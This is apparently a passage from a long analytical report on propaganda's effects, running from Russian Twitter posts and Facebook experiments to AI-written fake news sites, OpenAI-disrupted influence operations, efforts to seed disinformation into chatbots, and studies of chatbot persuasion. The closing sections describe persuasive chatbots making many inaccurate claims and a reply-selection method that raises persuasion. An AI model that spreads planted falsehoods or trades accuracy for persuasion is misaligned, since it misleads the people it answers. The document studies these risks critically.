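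In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds contained an average of about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user's feed contained none, and 10 percent of users accounted for 98 percent of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. Few of the people it reached followed its accounts. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures came from other users' retweets.

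Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their views more, both on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and on the choice between Trump and Clinton. They found no meaningful relationship for any of these. Their best estimate is that the posts lowered Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

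Trump won each of the three states that decided the election by less than 0.8 points. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they were as likely to vote as everyone else, the top of that range, a rise of 0.78 points among them, would be about 0.16 points across the electorate. That would have changed the gap between the candidates by a third of a point at most, too little to decide Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

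The study is weaker on smaller effects and on the heaviest users. For nearly all the issues, it can rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but it could have missed one as small as the effect of following progressive video creators for five months in 2024, which was about 0.1 standard deviations. Just 15 of the 1,496 people, or 1 percent, had 70 percent of the exposure, and that is too few to show much about how such people respond. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and Eady and colleagues could see what was in people's feeds but not what they read.

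The results also cover only Twitter. The agency was active on Facebook and Instagram too, and got far more reactions on Instagram than on Facebook. The study didn't examine the separate operation in which Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from Clinton's campaign. In *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Eady warns against concluding that the rest of the Russian effort had no impact. He and his colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election.

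### Experiments on users' feeds

Researchers can learn more by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. Before the 2020 election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to do this with tens of thousands of users who had agreed to take part.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and their opinions also stayed about the same.

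In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving had almost no effect on turnout or on hostility towards the other party. People who left Facebook may have become slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In another experiment during the same election, reported in 2025, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's feeds and detected no effect.

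These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook can transform an electorate. But Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around election day, while the feed experiments were still running. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that this made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual, and therefore a poor baseline. Most participants had also used the platforms for years, and six weeks away can't undo the effects of those years.

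An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that this second problem is real. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, such as the criminal investigations of Trump, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. If Facebook works similarly, turning its ranking off in 2020 would have had little effect even if turning it on had once had a large one.

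The content of the feed also matters. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds during the 2024 campaign. After about ten days, their feelings towards the other party had shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but ten days is a short time, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

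### Chinese government posting

American users can read whatever they like, and Russian employees had to compete with everyone else for those users' attention. The Chinese government censors social media and also writes posts of its own.

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 posts in the emails that people had written on government orders while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50 cent party", after their rumoured pay per post, but King and colleagues found no evidence of these payments. Nearly all the posts came from government offices, whose staff sent in copies to claim credit for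 completed assignments.

King and colleagues read 200 of these writers' posts, chosen at random, and found none that argued with anybody or taunted a foreign country. Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had mostly assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics. About 80 percent of the whole set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts also came in bursts. After the 2013 riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district within hours produced hundreds of posts about local economic development and the president's "China Dream".

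To find out whether other places did the same, King and colleagues searched 100 more counties for accounts that commented on government pages and had ten followers or fewer. These accounts also posted mostly cheerleading. The researchers then wrote to a sample of the owners, praised their comments and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of the known writers from Zhanggong and 19 percent of ordinary users.

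King and colleagues estimated the national total in three steps:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for propaganda, and 202 of them appeared in the emails. If the emails had missed posts at the same rate as accounts, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000 posts.
2. That is 0.53 posts per internet user. At the same rate, Jiangxi province produced about 10.65 million.
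3. Dividing by the number of internet users in Jiangxi and multiplying by the 618 million in China gives 448 million posts a year.

The final figure is less reliable than it looks. The second step of the calculation implies that Jiangxi had about 20 million internet users, but the third step uses 14.7 million. Using 20 million in both would give a total of about 328 million. The whole estimate is also based on one district, which has an unusually rich revolutionary history. The operation was still clearly huge, even though its posts made up only about one in 178 posts on commercial sites.

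King and colleagues infer that the Chinese government wants to distract people from events that could lead to protests. The bursts of posts after riots fit this well, and so does their earlier finding that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that might bring crowds together. But more than half of the posts appeared on government websites, and the largest burst marked a national holiday for honouring the dead. Officials may have written some of the posts to please their superiors by filling a quota. King and colleagues did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

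### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar's army used social media in a country where it faced far less competition. Mobile phones became affordable there only around 2014, and for many people Facebook was the whole internet. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018, a United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and recommended investigating the country's top generals for genocide.

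The mission called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing Facebook posts could read Burmese. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a secret military operation on Facebook. They ran pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other celebrities, and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In September 2017 military intelligence warned Buddhists on Facebook that Muslims were about to attack, and told Muslims the same about Buddhists. The Internet Research Agency had used a similar tactic in Houston, but in Myanmar the army was already burning villages.

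Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR, which concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed. BSR also wrote that the relationship between Facebook posts and offline violence was not fully understood, and the UN mission asked for an independent investigation of that relationship.

Yanagizawa-Drott compared places in Rwanda with better and worse radio reception, but neither body made a similar comparison for Facebook use. In 2012, when only about 1 percent of the country was online, violence displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. Soldiers carried out most of the killing in 2017, and their orders and weapons didn't depend on Facebook. It is plausible that the platform mattered more by persuading the Buddhist majority that the Rohingya deserved the violence, so that few people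 objected, but nobody has measured this effect.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Germany offers a better test because there are detailed records of both Facebook activity and violence. About a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, two German organisations recorded 3,335 incidents against them, including 225 arson attacks and 534 assaults. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examined whether Facebook helped cause these attacks, using data from 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

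The study used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party hostile to immigration, which let anyone post and didn't threaten to remove hateful comments. It used the number of posts about refugees each week, which ranged from 2 to 259, to measure when hostility was high, and the share of residents active on the page to measure where people were most exposed to it. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places with many users of the page than in otherwise similar places with few.

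Places with many AfD followers might respond more strongly to news about refugees even without Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore also estimated general Facebook use from the number of users on the page for Nutella, which has fans of every political persuasion. They got similar results, but the measure is crude because there were only about five Nutella users per municipality on average.

The main evidence comes from technical failures. In weeks when Facebook had a major outage, high hostility online no longer coincided with extra attacks in places with many users. Local internet failures had the same effect. The link between online hostility and attacks was also weaker in weeks when other news, such as the Brexit vote or the European football championship, displaced news about refugees.

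The local failures are weaker evidence than they seem. They affected only about 300 of nearly 500,000 combinations of municipality and week, and at the average rate, only two attacks would be expected in those 300. The Facebook outages are better evidence because they affected the whole country, which had about 30 incidents in a typical week. But only nine weeks had such outages, and since outages usually last for hours, it is surprising that they cancelled a whole week's effect.

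Müller and Schwarz think Facebook pushed some people who already hated refugees into acting on it, but they don't claim it created that hatred "out of thin air". The quick changes from week to week fit this explanation better than slow persuasion, and could come from anger or from coordination, as with *The Birth of a Nation*. In the published version (2021), they add that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports on the same subject.

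### Islamic State's recruitment

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, needed people to leave home and fight. By the end of 2015 about 30,000 foreigners had travelled to join it and other extremist groups there, according to the Soufan Group, a security consultancy. Islamic State's polished videos and busy Twitter accounts got much of the credit.

*The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015) estimated that ISIS supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in late 2014. Most had few followers, and a core of between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts was responsible for much of the group's success on Twitter. *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) compared what followers of pro-ISIS accounts posted before and after the group released new videos. Videos about the rewards of joining, such as comradeship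 and a religious purpose, increased support. Videos of brutal violence put most people off and appealed only to the most extreme. However, the study measured support by what people wrote online, and very few of them ever went to Syria.

Recruits also came in clusters. Several young men from one neighbourhood in the small Norwegian city of Fredrikstad went to Syria, as did dozens of people from the Brussels district of Molenbeek. If videos had been enough to recruit people, recruits should have come more evenly from places with internet access. The Soufan Group concluded that social media more often prepared people to be persuaded by friends and relatives than persuaded them on its own.

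Recruiters could sometimes replace those friends. The *New York Times* described in 2015 how Islamic State supporters spent months messaging a lonely young woman in rural Washington State, and sent her chocolate and books. She never joined. The attempt took several people many hours, and few movements can spare that much labour for each recruit.

### The dispute over averages

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, agree with Simon, Altay and Mercier that a small fringe who already want false or inflammatory content see most of it. The Russian posts on Twitter and the Islamic State accounts fit that pattern. On this view, exposure is mostly selective, and the internet mainly supplies people who would have looked for such material anyway.

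In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024), Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues reply that this understates the damage. Millions of Americans came to believe the 2020 election had been stolen, and some of them stormed the Capitol. But Trump and many other politicians made that claim on every available medium, so it is hard to say how much social media added.

Measures of how concentrated exposure is also depend on what researchers count. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated that posts marked as false by fact-checkers did little to reduce Americans' willingness to get a Covid vaccine in early 2021, because few people saw them. They estimated that accurate but misleading stories reduced willingness about 46 times as much. One of the most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune*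 report about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. Studies that count only false stories or foreign accounts will miss propaganda that uses accurate stories to mislead.

Randomized experiments can also miss effects on whole communities. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, local newspaper and politicians stay the same. If Facebook does harm by changing what a whole town talks about, or by making politicians angrier, it will affect people with altered feeds and people without them alike, and researchers will find no difference between the two groups.

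For elections, the evidence favours Budak and colleagues, since neither the Russian posts nor the 2020 experiments influenced enough people to matter. Violence needs far fewer people, so propaganda's effect on it depends on whether the small minority who see most of the material would have done the same without it. Evidence from the Facebook outages in Germany suggests that some would not have, though it covers only nine weeks. A similar test for Myanmar would need Facebook's records of what people in each township saw during 2017.

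## Does cheap AI-generated content reach and move more people?

An online propagandist has to make content, get people to see it and get them to believe it. Generative AI helps most with making content. It can write an article in seconds, translate it and create a portrait of a reporter who doesn't exist. It does little to get the content seen, because a new website or account starts without readers. It makes the content somewhat more believable by removing the clumsy grammar that often gave foreign propagandists away, but readers still have no particular reason to trust an unknown source.

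How much a campaign gains from cheap AI-generated content depends on how much of its budget was going to writing. Suppose it spends 20 percent on writing and 80 percent on reaching people. If AI makes the writing free, the same budget can reach at most 25 percent more people, because 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If writing takes 90 percent of the budget, the campaign can reach up to ten times as many. Russia's Internet Research Agency was probably closer to the second case. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* recounts that the agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. This took hundreds of staff, but some of them also spent time befriending real Americans, which was how the agency found its audience.

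Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, thought early on that reaching people was harder than producing content. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI helps produce and translate more content, but doesn't help put it in front of people in a way that seems credible. All the campaigns OpenAI had disrupted by then mixed AI content with human work.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

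A Russian influence operation ran DC Weekly, a site that looked like a small American news outlet but whose journalists didn't exist. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after it adopted AI. At first the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. On 20 September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the site's sentences stopped matching those on other pages, and because one article from that day carried a note that GPT-3 had generated it.

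After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that busier period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to write about.

The site already had enough material before it used AI. It published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, about 94 a day, and for most of that time it copied them. Copying takes almost no work, so AI can't have saved the operators much writing. Instead, AI gave them text that readers couldn't easily trace to RT and let them control the slant. Instructions that leaked into the articles told the model to be cynical about NATO and the US government, or to favour Republicans. The operators could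 now add their politics to an ordinary news report, so they no longer needed sources that already shared their views. They also had AI score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use.

Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects too. Their main measure is the entropy of each article's topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article about topic i. H is zero for an article about one topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how mixed individual articles were, not how many subjects the whole site covered. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The wider range of sources and the clear rise in stories about guns and crime, which the wars in Ukraine and Israel only partly explain, are better evidence of broader coverage.

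To test persuasion, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. Experienced partisan writers had written the older articles, so being about as persuasive is a good result for AI. But like other survey experiments, this one can't measure how many people would have read the articles on their own.

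DC Weekly's successes came from a dozen or so carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one claiming that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The site's thousands of other articles probably served mainly to make it look real, so that people would believe the invented ones.

### Eighty-four fake French news sites

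After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, similar sites soon appeared, and by 2025 many were in French. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 articles from 84 such sites, which belonged to a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. They compared this collection, PROPAGIA, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the newspaper group that owns *Ouest-France*.

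Published text on 50 of the 84 sites contained traces of AI. Some articles were presented as the work of an expert with more than 30 years of experience, and others switched to English mid-sentence. One ended with a ten-point checklist of instructions to the model, which included removing any mention of other media, condemning President Emmanuel Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian army's leaders, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin.

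The rest of the collection fits those instructions. On average, 11 percent of the sentences in a fake article contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in the real newspapers. The fake articles were also vaguer, more opinionated and more negative, especially towards the end. One complained that Macron's government had made an economic crisis worse by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. Icard and colleagues point out that the two sets of articles differ in purpose as well as authorship. A human propagandist given the same ten instructions would also have quoted fewer people than the newspapers did.

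Goldstein and colleagues had expected varied wording to make AI campaigns harder to detect, but these operators mostly wasted that advantage. About 10 percent of their articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the real ones. The leaked instructions suggest that many of the articles went online unchecked. The operators may not have expected regular readers, since even a site without them can give a false story a respectable-looking link.

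Security researchers at Insikt Group believe the operators ran uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the articles. A model usually changes AI-written text less than human text, and the results for all three Llama models fitted this pattern. But so did the results for two models related to the French model Mistral, so the test supports Insikt Group's view but doesn't prove it. If Insikt Group is right, no AI company could have stopped the operation by closing an account.

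The same operation, Storm-1516, has also drawn a large audience on social media. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites an estimate by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that the operation had spread 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025. The claims had drawn 274 million views, an average of about eight million each. But one person can account for many views, and some may come from automated accounts. Like Creel's audience figures, the estimate does not measure how many people believed what they saw.

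### How investigators rate a campaign

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. It has six categories:

1. The campaign stays within one community on one platform.
2. It either spreads to new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
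4. It moves beyond social media, for example when news outlets repeat its claims.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Investigators can use the scale quickly because they can usually find out who repeated a story. But it ranks the kinds of places a message reached, not how many people saw or believed it. A campaign can reach category 4 with articles that hardly anyone reads, while one with millions of views on a single platform may stay in category 2. The steps aren't equal, so a 4 doesn't mean twice the impact of a 2. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above category 1 or 2.

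### "Dark Clark"

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced the first operation it had rated 5. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented person who appeared to run a research institute, the Social Research Center. Russians controlled the institute, and their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

The institute presented itself as a research centre on relations between India and Latin America. It had real local employees, and the Russians discussed their wages and decided whom to hire and fire. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know who they were working for and did their research in good faith. They seem to have written much of what the institute published without AI. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI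 Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the institute published more than 60 articles. Honest research on Indian migrants could give the institute a reputation for the Russians to use later, even though the research itself does nothing to harm Ukraine.

In August, OpenAI had exposed a cheaper version of the same idea. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. According to Lautman, the institute copied other people's research and credited articles to researchers who hadn't written them. Anyone who contacted those researchers could have discovered the fraud, whereas the Social Research Center's employees, if asked, would truthfully have said they had done the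 work.

One of Dark Clark's most successful tricks didn't need AI. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Polish civilians during the Second World War. Peruvian and Polish media ran stories about the events, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

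The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

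People who already distrusted their government may have found the Bolivian story plausible, and they had no quick way to check it. They could also act on it without being convinced, since filling a few buckets wastes little effort if the rumour is false. The denial shows that officials took the story seriously, but not how many people believed it, because a government has good reason to deny a rumour like that early.

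The campaign used surprisingly little AI in its public work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content, though they may have used other tools. In the reports, the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, as propagandists often do. There is stronger evidence for a high rating than those reports, because the news stories, fact-checks and official denials are public.

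### "Bogus Bylines"

The second operation OpenAI exposed that day came from Iran. It invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered their articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, counting republished copies. The first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, with more of them after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

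The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the emails to editors. In this case, AI probably did help them be believed. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University disinformation researcher who helped study DC Weekly, told NPR that it made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before they appear.

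The accounts were poorly disguised in other ways too. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information about the account showed that it was based in Iran.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. Because the operators, subject and AI tools were the same, the contrast suggests that an existing outlet's audience helped them more than a large number of comments did. Almost 100 articles in 15 months is between six and seven a month, about as many as DC Weekly published in two hours.

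However, the rating overstates how successful the articles were. Johnson reports that they often drew few comments or reactions. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but only some would have seen any particular article, and fewer would have read it.

OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If OpenAI judges reach by the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, since getting into a news outlet puts a campaign in category 4. OpenAI also knows only about operations that used its models and that it caught. Campaigns that run their own models, as the French sites seem to have done, may not follow the same pattern.

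### Propagandists' office work

Much of what propagandists ask AI to do is ordinary office work. The Chinese-origin operation that criticised American data centres used ChatGPT to write work reports, format spreadsheets and write code for managing its accounts, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). It also tried to reach an influencer's audience by inventing Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged the influencer to criticise the United States.

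*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes similar uses from a threat report published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude to help write the guiding principles for their campaigns and prepare for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news service, used it to produce articles. DiResta concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it's still uncertain whether they influence public opinion.

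Faster office work could make a small team more productive even if readers never see any AI-written text. But it may not help the people who fund the propaganda. A propagandist who can produce an impressive report in minutes can make a failed campaign look like a success, and a superior who relies on such reports may keep paying for it. The Chinese officials whom King and colleagues studied also sent copies of their posts to their superiors for credit, so this problem is older than AI. OpenAI has an interest in describing its product's contribution as modest, but its judgement that both October operations resembled pre-AI operations fits the details it published.

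These cases also differ greatly from the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues described, which would need little human supervision. In Dark Clark, people managed the employees, and people at schools and newspapers unwittingly spread the story about Bandera. AI agents may eventually take over some of this work, but they would still need someone with an audience to cooperate.

### Is supply or attention the limit?

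In these cases, the campaigns that produced the most content did not do best, which suggests that a lack of content had not been holding propagandists back. The Iranian comments got almost no response, and DC Weekly became known for only a few of its more than 20,000 stories. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that more supply doesn't create more demand.

The best counterargument is that propaganda works like a lottery. Most false stories fail, but nobody can predict which will take off, so a propagandist who publishes more of them gets more chances. Suppose each story has one chance in 1,000 of spreading widely. With 100 stories, the chance that at least one of them spreads is about 10 percent:

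1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If each story independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 stories succeeds is about 63 percent. AI would then greatly help propagandists, even if people paid no more attention to propaganda overall and the average story still failed.

DC Weekly's record only partly fits this model. Its operators carefully invented the stories that succeeded, rather than publishing thousands of similar ones and having a few spread by chance. The operation also spread its stories through social media and news outlets in several countries. Publishing more stories achieves little if a story from an unknown account has almost no chance of spreading, but it helps more if the publisher already has a network to promote them, as Storm-1516 apparently does.

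Supply can also run short in particular places. The Dark Clark operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and targeted several Spanish-speaking countries at once. Without AI they would have needed good translators, and perhaps more time. Speed matters most in a crisis, when many people are looking for news and officials haven't yet said much. The fake recording about La Paz's water came at such a moment, so the operators didn't have to create demand for news. A voice actor could have made a similar recording, but AI makes it easier to produce one while the protest is still going on.

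I think most of the campaigns that investigators have described were limited more by attention than by credibility, and that credibility mattered because it was one way to get attention. AI has so far been most useful to people who already had a way to reach an audience.

### Writing for chatbots

Some propagandists may be trying to get their material into chatbots' answers so that they don't have to attract readers themselves. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet its sites attract few readers. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are intended for software that gathers web pages to train chatbots or help them answer questions about the news.

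In March 2025 NewsGuard reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers. Most users would probably get false answers less often, because some of NewsGuard's questions assumed that the story was true and others asked for help spreading it.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures for four chatbots. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. Both studies are from 2025, and chatbots have changed a great deal since.

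If chatbots repeat the network's stories because it publishes so many articles, supply would matter, and AI could make this kind of propaganda far more effective by making articles cheaper to produce. If chatbots repeat the stories because they can find nothing better on an obscure subject, a few pages would work about as well as millions, and journalists could fix the problem by covering that subject. The low figures and the narrow questions fit the second explanation better.

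## Do chatbots persuade better than earlier media?

A chatbot can respond to each person's objections. Newspapers, films and radio send everyone the same message, so a listener who thought of a good argument against Father Coughlin got no reply. Canvassers and recruiters do reply, but only to one person at a time. Islamic State's supporters spent months messaging one lonely woman. With a chatbot, a single operator could keep up thousands of such conversations at once.

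Campaigns had already tried to tailor messages to individual voters. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this took a lot of work, because someone had to profile the voters and write the messages, and that it still involved no dialogue.

Early tests of AI propaganda involved no dialogue either. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3. The GPT-3 articles were highly persuasive, and sometimes as persuasive as the originals when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or picked the best results. AI could therefore roughly match an existing form of propaganda, but the study didn't test how persuasive a conversation could be.

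### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

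Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversations moved opinions 41 percent more than these messages did for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5, or about three points on the scale. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. A gap of three points is easy to miss in a smaller study, so the results may not conflict. But people probably also read more in a nine-minute conversation than in a 200-word message, so length may explain some of the advantage.

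Larger models were more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The way developers refined a model afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Propagandists who run their own models, as the operators of the fake French news sites apparently did, could use the same method.

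Personal information about the participants added only about 0.4 points. Instructions to use facts and evidence helped much more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

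Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, it rated only 62 percent of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

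The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones.

### Candidates and advertisements

A 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. In the United States, more than 2,300 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These points measure preference rather than votes, so a Trump supporter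 who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland, and it was also large in Massachusetts, where people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Massachusetts result fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more people when the ballot has no party labels. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

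Much of the chatbots' effect again seemed to come from facts. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from using them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, despite instructions to be factual.

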